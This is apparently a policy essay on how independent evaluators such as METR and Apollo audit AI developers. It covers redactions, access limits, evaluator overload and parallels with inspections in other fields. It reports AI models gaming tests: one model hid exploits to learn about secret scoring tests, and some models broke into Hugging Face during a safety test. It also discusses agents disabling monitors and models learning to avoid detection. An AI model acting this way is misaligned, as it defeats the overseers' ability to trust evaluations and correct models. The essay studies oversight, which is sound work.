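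METR says that any company could leave the process without public notice until the company approved the release of its information. This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose that 20% of companies have a serious problem that METR would find, and that half of those companies leave after reading their private report. If no others leave, only about 11% of the remaining companies have the problem. If METR had to name every company that starts the process, readers could see which ones had left.

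Some redactions were also undisclosed. Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states that no redacted information was important to those conclusions except where noted in the report, but readers have to trust its judgement on this.

METR describes how its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping weak claims is reasonable, but the report becomes biased if unflattering claims need stronger evidence than flattering ones. METR could reduce this risk by giving the final decision to a colleague who has no dealings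 with the companies.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR's study of Anthropic gave it deeper access to a single company, but the public saw little of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the material it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents.

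METR held about 15 interviews on a wide range of subjects, excluding particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for the study. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but this estimate was very uncertain. It saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding.

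METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

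Outsiders can check some of METR's conclusions better than others. The estimate that the pace of progress has doubled draws partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already reported 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. So most of the acceleration was already public, although both figures depend on Anthropic's own index.

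Readers have much less evidence for the claim that progress faces no major obstacles because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This part of the report matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR also had the least confidence in it, so an independent review of the evidence would be especially useful.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

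This is a serious argument, because a study of dangerous acceleration should not cause more of it. But outsiders can't tell whether the argument applies to a particular redaction, since they can't see what Anthropic removed. A second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its legal powers to obtain the report.

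Anthropic does not seem to have controlled METR's verdicts. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May 2026, METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that an earlier risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

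METR has also supported Anthropic's decisions. When it reviewed a report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. This kind of check is useful because the evaluator has seen both versions. But METR said it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. So although the unfavourable verdicts show that Anthropic lets METR criticise it, METR may not have seen everything relevant.

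### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 place assessors from four outside groups inside the company, on terms that differ by group. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that this work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether demanding tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Apollo's access is limited to these questions, specific models and agreed periods. OpenAI may withhold information when sharing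 it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

A similar rule applies to Apollo's two public reports. According to Apollo's outline, reproduced by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

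The ban on hiding bad news is hard to enforce because the same fact can be both unfavourable and confidential. For example, a log showing how an agent disabled a monitoring system would reveal a failure, but an attacker could also learn from it how the system works, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to redact it. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is therefore the stronger protection, because it does not require anyone to prove OpenAI's motive.

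Under an extra restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if it can establish the information independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation of the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An attestation has some value because it makes OpenAI publicly responsible for a statement that might otherwise be only one employee's recollection. It also protects OpenAI from employees' mistakes. But when Apollo has no other way to confirm an employee's account, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it as evidence.

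A refusal to confirm a fact can be evidence that the fact is damaging. Suppose 20% of the facts Apollo asks about are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 60% of those and 10% of the rest. A refused fact then has a 60% chance of being damaging. Readers can make this inference only if Apollo discloses each refusal and describes its subject. If Apollo reports only that OpenAI refused several requests, readers can't tell which conclusion to doubt.

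METR has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run, and it can test checkpoints and examine rollouts and monitoring records. It also plans a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement on this.

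Examining a single run limits what METR can conclude from this first phase. If METR drew 3,000 rollouts at random, recognised every failure and found none, it could conclude that the failure rate in that run was no more than about 0.1%. This would give no statistical bound for OpenAI's other runs, because OpenAI did not select this one at random. The largest run is still a sensible place to start if it produces the most capable model, and letting METR investigate it freely is more useful than giving METR a brief look at many runs that OpenAI had prepared.

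Of the other two groups, Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. thezvi considers this role closer to contract work than to outside assessment. Goodfire's findings could still make the models safer, but the public should not treat them as an independent verdict the way it might treat METR's or Apollo's.

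### The dispute over employee-level access

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

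Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Von Arx argues that conversations with employees help outside researchers find what they have overlooked.

A rough calculation shows how much this rule could matter. Suppose 200 employees work on relevant projects and five of them know about a serious problem. The table gives the chance that the evaluator hears from at least one of the five under different rules.

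| How the evaluator hears from employees | Chance of hearing from someone who knows |
|---|---|
| It interviews 15 employees chosen at random | 33% |
| The company chooses 15 employees and leaves out the five | 0% |
| Anyone can speak in confidence, and each of the five does so with 30% probability | 83% |
| The company learns of each approach, and the probability falls to 5% | 23% |

The calculation assumes a willingness to speak and treats each person's decision as independent. But an open channel can be more useful than a random sample of interviews, because people who know about a problem can come forward. A rule that identifies them to their employer removes much of this advantage, even if the employer never blocks a conversation.

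Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, also criticised the agreements. He had been the technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Boise State Public Radio, he said that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. His conflict with the company gives him reason to be critical, but he also has direct experience of how OpenAI works with evaluators.

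OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

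Developers have good reasons to limit access, since internal messages contain business plans, security details and personal matters unrelated to an evaluation. Messages can also be poor evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. A promise of "employee-like access" is also vague, because ordinary employees may not be able to open every project's files.

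Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it only by codename. Such measures weaken the argument against letting evaluators see secrets, but not the argument against publishing them. A drawback is that colleagues who don't know about a project can't check its results.

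One compromise would give evaluators wide access but restrict what they can publish. They could search messages for terms related to their claims, with each search recorded, and speak to anyone in confidence. OpenAI would keep its right to redact secrets from the public report. Apollo's agreement restricts both access and publication, so outsiders can't assume that Apollo has seen everything relevant but can't publish it.

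### Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Arms control inspectors face the same conflict between secrecy and verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through a procedure called managed access.

Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also use random selective access, in which it asks inspectors to choose a given number or percentage of buildings to inspect.

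Random selective access keeps most of a site private without letting the state decide what inspectors see. Suppose two of a site's 40 buildings contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors choose ten at random. They have about a 44% chance of choosing at least one of the two, although 30 buildings remain closed. An AI developer could similarly let an evaluator choose ten of 40 internal projects at random and keep the records of the other 30 private.

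The inspected state must also make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. An AI developer under a similar duty could not simply refuse to share a dataset. It might instead let one assessor read it on site, or run the assessor's search and reveal only whether the dataset contains answers to a particular test. This approach works best for narrow questions, since it is much easier to find copied test answers than to show that nothing in the training data encourages subversion.

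The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. Apollo's right to describe redactions and refusals serves a similar purpose. But the treaty gives inspectors a much stronger starting position, because the inspected state can't refuse the inspection. The organisation's Executive Council can block an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. A developer with no legal duty to admit evaluators can protect its secrets by refusing the whole assessment.

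No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure is detailed but untested in practice. Its rules are still a useful model, especially the inspected state's duty to offer another form of proof when it refuses access.

### Conditions for a reliable result

A problem becomes public through a negotiated check only if it lies within the agreed scope, the evaluator finds it and the finding reaches the published report. Let a, d and r be the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming that the previous step has succeeded. The chance that readers learn of the problem is then:

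a × d × r

As before, a clean full study with 90% sensitivity lowers the chance that one of the invented evaluator's models is hazardous from 25% to about 3%. Suppose the agreement covers only 60% of the places the hazard might be, and the developer quietly keeps 30% of findings out of the report. If the model is hazardous, readers would then learn of it only 38% of the time, and a clean report would leave a 17% chance that the model is hazardous.

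If the evaluator can disclose every removal, a clean report with no removals leaves a 13.3% chance of a hazard. If the evaluator also publishes the scope, readers can see that the chance is 1.7% within the scope and 11.6% outside it. Without extra testing, the report then supports a strong conclusion about the part the evaluator examined.

This reasoning suggests six conditions for a reliable negotiated check:

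- The evaluator picks the sample within the agreed scope. If the developer picks it, d can fall to zero without anyone noticing.
- The evaluator publishes the scope, so that readers don't apply the result to models or records that nobody examined.
- The evaluator can report refusals and redactions. Otherwise readers may mistake missing evidence for a clean result.
- The developer can't veto findings.
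- The evaluator can check key facts without relying on the developer's word, for example by running its own tests or comparing separate records.
- The evaluator's payment and future access do not depend on the result.

The table applies these conditions to the three cases with the most detailed public terms. The last column covers Apollo's agreement because its reports are still to come.

| Condition | METR on four companies | METR on Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
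|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator picks the sample | Partly: companies supplied the information | Partly: Anthropic met most requests but excluded some topics | Partly: OpenAI selects the staff, but Apollo can suggest names |
| Scope is public | Yes | In summary: Anthropic redacted the detailed description | Yes |
| Refusals and redactions are reportable | Partly: companies could leave silently | Yes | Yes |
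| No veto over findings | Partly: companies could not block the report but could withdraw from it | Yes for conclusions, no for evidence | Yes for conclusions, no for evidence |
| Key facts can be checked independently | Partly: METR tested the models itself | Partly: METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied | Partly: Apollo can run its own tests |
| Payment and future access do not depend on the result | No payment, but future access is voluntary | No payment, but future access is voluntary | Future access is voluntary |

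METR's agreement with OpenAI meets the sampling condition better than any of these, because METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI has also published the scope, but it will decide whether to run later phases and what they cover.

No case fully meets the last condition, because voluntary access can end. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to new models in September 2026. It later regained access, but no UK law requires developers to let it test their models. If the hypothetical evaluator lost access for two months, it would miss two of its 12 models, including an average of 0.5 hazardous ones. Restoring access would not undo any harm from a model released during the gap.

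A contract could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a fixed number of assessments, requiring notice before access ends, and letting the evaluator announce any interruption. A legal duty to be audited gives stronger protection. The Illinois law requires the largest developers to be audited, but they still hire the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay auditors instead.

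Technology can remove the need to negotiate some terms. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test with unpublished safety prompts that it kept secret from Google, while Google kept the model's weights secret from AVERI.

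Both sides approved the software before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave. They relied on hardware attestation, in which the machine provides cryptographic proof of the code it is running. In Apollo's agreement, attestation instead means that the company vouches for a fact. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, so Google could not tailor the model to the prompts or change the score.

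A secure enclave helps most with tests that run fixed prompts on a model. The evaluator still needs proof that the tested weights are the ones the company uses. An enclave can't replace interviews or show that a company has handed over all its incident records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how strong a conclusion a particular audit can support. At higher levels, the conclusion depends less on the company's honesty. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems at level 1 to continuous verification at level 4, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

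By this description, the three cases in the table belong towards the lower end of the scale. Each has an end date and relies on the company to supply complete and honest records. Extra weeks of work alone would not move them up. The evaluators would also need continuing access and ways to detect altered or missing records, such as logs that the company can't change without leaving a trace.

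## How overload changes the results

Good access and fair terms do not help much if an evaluator has more work than it can do well. This can happen even if its staff have free weeks during the year, because models arrive at uneven intervals.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Suppose a single team evaluates models one at a time. A study takes four weeks on average, so the team can finish 13 a year. The load is the share of the team's time that incoming work fills. If both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the studies vary at random (queueing theory usually assumes an exponential distribution for each), the average wait before a study starts is:

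Mean wait = average study length × load / (1 − load)

The average number of unfinished models ahead of a new one is load / (1 − load). This is one at 50% load, four at 80% and nine at 90%, and each adds an average of four weeks to the wait.

| Load | Models a year | Mean wait | Studies finished within eight weeks of arrival | Mean wait if studies take three weeks instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 4 weeks | 63% | 1.8 weeks |
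| 80% | 10.4 | 16 weeks | 33% | 4.5 weeks |
| 90% | 11.7 | 36 weeks | 18% | 6.2 weeks |

Between the last two rows, the team receives about one more model a year, and the wait more than doubles. At 100% load, the queue grows without limit. But the team can miss deadlines at much lower loads. If developers release their models eight weeks after submitting them, a team that is idle half the time finishes only 63% of its studies before release.

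The last column shows why an evaluator under pressure would shorten its studies. At 90% load, cutting a quarter of the work from each study reduces the wait from 36 weeks to about six. The hazards that the shorter studies miss are much harder to notice than the shorter queue.

### Where the missing time comes from

If the release date stays the same, the evaluator has to save time within each study. It can't save much on setup, because an agent can't run until someone has connected its tools. After the runs, staff read records, look for errors in the test and investigate odd results, and this work is the easiest to skip.

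Suppose a study produces 500 transcripts and a person needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take one person about two working weeks. In two days, that person can read only 96. If three of the 500 show the model doing something alarming, a random sample of 96 has a 47% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator can give the rest to an automated grader, but the grader may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody told it to look for.

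Faults in the test can also go unnoticed when nobody reads the records. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs reports that staff at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) analysed their logs and found a data leak in a scaffold for τ-bench. They removed the scaffold in December 2025. The logs also showed that agents' final answers broke the benchmark's explicit instructions in more than 60% of failed tasks. An evaluator who looks only at the score can't tell an agent that lacked the skill from one that had it but ignored the instructions.

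These faults can make a model look either safer or less safe. A broken tool lowers the score, while a leak or unnoticed cheating raises it. Following up an odd finding is the hardest part of an evaluation to protect, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take or whether it will reveal anything.

### One clean result at three depths

The invented evaluator believes before testing that a model has a 25% chance of being hazardous. If its studies have sensitivity s and never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model is hazardous after a clean result is:

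0.25(1 − s) / (1 − 0.25s)

The table applies this to all 12 models in a year, of which three are hazardous.

| Sensitivity | Hazards found on average | Models that pass on average | Chance that a passed model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.3 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 11.4 | 21% |
| No study | 0 | 12 | 25% |

At 20% sensitivity, a clean result is only slightly more informative than no study. A reader who mistakes it for the result of a full study will think the chance of a hazard is 3%, when it is more than six times as high.

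The published result can look the same in all three cases. Evaluators can list the same benchmarks and truthfully write "We found no dangerous capability" regardless of how sensitive their tests were. The cases differ in how many transcripts people read, how hard they tried to elicit the capability, and which odd results they followed up.

The evaluator's track record is also not enough to tell whether overload has lowered its sensitivity. If there are three hazardous models in a year, an evaluator with 90% sensitivity has a 97% chance of finding at least two, and one with 50% sensitivity has a 50% chance. A year with two findings is therefore consistent with either level of sensitivity. If the number of findings falls, the evaluator may be overloaded, or developers may be making safer models.

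A single sensitivity figure can also hide which kinds of hazards the evaluator misses. Suppose half of all hazards are obvious and half are subtle, and a hurried study finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 50%, but nine out of ten of the hazards it misses are subtle.

### Patent examiners with less time

No one has measured how much sensitivity AI evaluators lose when they hurry, but researchers have studied the same problem in older kinds of inspection. The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office, which sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on 1.4 million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012.

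Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted time per application by about 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotions, so their results don't just reflect differences in strictness between examiners. Supervisors assign applications largely at random, so senior examiners probably don't receive better ones.

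As their time shrank, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. They also rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources. In a 2017 submission to the patent office, *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rises by about 19 percentage points, or 27%, when time falls by roughly half. If both figures start from the GS-7 rate, grants rise from about 70% of applications to 89%, and refusals fall by nearly two-thirds, from 30% to 11%.

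Experience could explain some of the rise in grant rates after promotion, and Frakes and Wasserman warn that the effects of experience and promotion are hard to separate, especially in the lower grades. But examiners' grant rates fell the longer they stayed in one grade, then rose again at the next promotion. This pattern fits having less time better than having more experience. After the last promotions, senior colleagues also stop reviewing examiners' decisions, which may explain part of the rise.

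A higher grant rate is a problem only if the extra patents are bad. The original study assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. In a revised version, Frakes and Wasserman also found evidence that the extra patents were of below-average quality. They estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

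### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs. It must meet them for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing fees that pay for its staff. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals cluster just before the deadlines. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen to just over a twelfth of its peak.

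Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. If 5% of other drugs received one, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline would. The odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They suggest that rushing leaves less time for the last stage of a review, when officials work out the label and the plan for managing risks.

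Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would produce the same pattern even if haste did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the drugs with others that the FDA approved at a similar stage before it had deadlines, and got similar results. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, report clear errors in the data and say that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding variables, they find that the link to safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that approvals cluster near the deadline, but whether this clustering causes harm is still disputed.

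### Food inspectors and financial auditors

Inspection quality can decline even on an ordinary working day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections. Each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15% fewer citations for violations, so the fourth would produce about 9% fewer than the first. Citations also fell by 5.07% when an inspection was likely to keep the inspector at work past the usual time. Ibanez and Toffel found that the decline over the day was not due to inspectors saving cleaner establishments for later.

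The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors could detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled another effect, in which inspectors become stricter after visiting a place with many violations. The figure therefore does not measure fatigue alone. According to Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the sample contains 12,017 inspections, with an average of 2.42 violations each.

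Results from financial auditing are mixed. Many companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors are busiest soon afterwards. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009. Companies with a December year-end had larger abnormal accruals, which are gaps between reported profit and cash flow that the company's operations do not explain. They were also more likely to meet or just beat certain earnings benchmarks. Both patterns were stronger when more of an auditor's clients shared a year-end.

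Abnormal accruals are only an indirect sign of a poor audit, and companies that choose a December year-end may differ from others. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* (2019) addresses the second problem by following companies that moved their year-end into or out of the busy season. Those that moved to a quieter period paid lower fees, but audit quality did not change. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality*, which compares the workloads of audit offices from 2004 to 2015, links heavier busy seasons to lower quality for clients of firms outside the Big Four. Smaller firms may have fewer spare staff, and most AI evaluators are also small.

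### What carries over to AI evaluation

The patent evidence is the most relevant because the burden of proof is similar. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to refuse it must grant the patent. In many AI evaluations, a tester who finds nothing likewise reports a clean result. In both cases, less searching leads to more approvals even if nobody lowers the standard on purpose. Examiners also gave up the slowest kind of rejection, which suggests that hurried AI evaluators would start missing subtle hazards before obvious ones.

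The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI evaluation, because patent examiners and food inspectors handle many similar cases, while an AI evaluator does a few long studies that differ from one another. Fatigue also affects only the people who design the tests, read the logs and interpret the results, not the automated tests. Using automated graders for more of this work reduces the effect of fatigue but makes the evaluator rely more on what the graders can recognise.

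AI also has no equivalent of the drug data. When the FDA approves an unsafe drug, later warnings and withdrawals can reveal the mistake. No public register lists AI models that turned out to be hazardous after a clean evaluation, so nobody can yet compare hurried and unhurried evaluations this way.

### Evidence from AI evaluators

The direct evidence on overload in AI evaluation comes mainly from evaluators themselves. In July 2026, for example, Axios reported their complaints about short testing windows and restricted access. These accounts are good evidence that evaluators are under pressure, but none measures how many hazards they have missed because of it.

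By the end of April 2026, HAL's staff had stopped evaluating new models so that they could work on reliability, choosing depth over coverage. According to the Hugging Face article, headline scores in the field are still too noisy, and reducing the noise is expensive. The article does not say that HAL's staff had more work than they could handle, so the pause is evidence of a trade-off rather than of overload. Some runs evidently continued or resumed, because HAL's total grew from 26,597 rollouts in April to 29,923 by October.

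While a leaderboard pauses to improve its methods, the newest models have no entry, and readers may rely on the developers' own scores instead. A missing entry is still better than an unreliable one if readers can see that the model is missing and why.

Several evaluations disclosed in 2026 had faulty test environments. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol could extract hidden source code containing the expected answer to one of its tasks. The Hugging Face article made HAL's leaking scaffold more widely known. None of these accounts ties the errors to overload. An Axios article describes both the July breach and the shortage of time and computing budget, but does not claim that one caused the other.

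Overload could still have contributed, since checking a test environment takes staff time. But as models get better at finding weaknesses, a well-staffed evaluator could make the same mistakes. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

The same Axios article gives one hint of how scarcity might lead to riskier tests. Chris Canal of EquiStamp worried about having to buy unpublished vulnerabilities for a test, and one AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new ones instead. That would save money but take the test out of a closed environment. Axios does not report that anyone ran such a test.

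### METR's inconclusive result

METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluator can publish a result it does not trust. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to score its work.

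METR published three estimates, which differ in how they count the attempts in which it detected cheating.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all: it discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given: beyond the reliable range |

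METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting all those attempts as failures could underestimate a model that might have solved a task without cheating.

How METR treats cheating could change decisions based on its results. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. The first interval lies entirely below that threshold, while the second extends far above it. If METR had published only its usual estimate, readers could not have known that the conclusion depended on how it treated cheating.

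The result also shows how overload could make a model look more capable than it is. METR can exclude only the cheating it detects. If hurried staff missed cheating in some attempts, those attempts would count as successes, and the estimate would rise from 11.3 hours towards 270 hours.

After the test failed, METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion rests partly on scores supplied by OpenAI.

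OpenAI had detected and reported several incidents in which the model misbehaved openly, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

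METR also discloses in the report that OpenAI had to approve the text and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of this review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The report would have been more useful if METR had included the staff time it spent and an estimate of how much cheating it failed to detect.

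### Minimum periods and booked slots

A minimum evaluation period stops a developer from allowing two days for work that needs weeks, but it does not give the evaluator more staff. If the invented evaluator must spend at least ten weeks of staff time on each model, its 60 weeks cover six models. If sensitivity rises with study length as before, reaching 70% at ten weeks, those six studies find about one hazard on average, compared with 1.5 from 12 five-week studies.

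A long minimum study length can reduce the number of hazards found if the other models are released unchecked. If those models have to wait instead, the backlog grows by six models a year, and developers will press for exceptions. A shorter minimum makes sense where it prevents nearly worthless studies of a week or two. The rule should also account for staff time, because a four-week study may include only a few days of work if the same people are testing three other models.

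Longer minimum evaluation times require more evaluation capacity. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the patent office could charge higher fees to pay for longer examinations. A regulator could do the same for AI evaluations and pass the money to evaluators.

Booking slots reduces waiting without extra money, because much of the waiting comes from uneven arrivals. If every study took exactly four weeks, the mean waits of 4, 16 and 36 weeks would fall by half. If models also arrived on fixed dates four weeks apart, the team could work at full capacity with no queue. Real projects run late, so an evaluator would have to leave some slots free. Developers would also have to share their release plans. In discussions with food inspectors, Ibanez and Toffel found that managers could often limit or smooth the number of daily inspections at no extra cost.

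Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for starting evaluations before release, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. An earlier start also gives evaluators more calendar time. But they still need the same number of staff weeks, plus more to check whether the finished model differs from the version they tested.

### "Not assessed" and other honest labels

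An evaluator that has no time for a proper study needs the right to label a risk "not assessed". A test with 20% sensitivity misses four out of five real problems, so a clean result from it gives readers little more information than no study. Readers therefore lose almost nothing when the evaluator uses the label instead, and they won't mistake a brief check for a full study. Evaluators can apply the label to one risk at a time, for example by reporting a result for hacking and none for biology.

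An evaluator might use the label to avoid an awkward finding, and a developer might submit several models at once in the hope that some will go unassessed. To prevent this, the evaluator could publish its reason each time it uses the label, and choose at random when it has to drop one of several similar models. A contract or a law could also require extra safeguards until someone has assessed the model. Without that requirement, a developer loses nothing when its model gets the label, and after a long run of such labels it could stop expecting checks at all (the capacity trap).

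For studies that an evaluator has started but could not finish as planned, a report should include:

- the work the evaluator planned and the part it completed;
- the staff time it spent;
- the share of transcripts that people read, and what it left to automated graders;
- odd results and known faults in the test that nobody had time to investigate;
- the estimated sensitivity for each main risk, or a statement that it is unknown.

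The gap between planned and completed work is the most direct sign of overload, and an evaluator can make it harder to hide by publishing the plan before the study begins. Signing reports would also help, because outsiders could then see when the same few people had worked on many models in a month. In *Does Audit Partner Workload Compression Affect Audit Quality?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) were able to calculate the workloads of individual audit partners in China because Chinese law requires auditors to sign their reports.

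Software can record some of this automatically. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a standard format for evaluation results, along with tools that convert logs from common evaluation software, including Inspect, into that format. Dozens of contributors have added results, according to the Hugging Face article. Such a format can record what an agent did, but it can't show how carefully anyone read the log.

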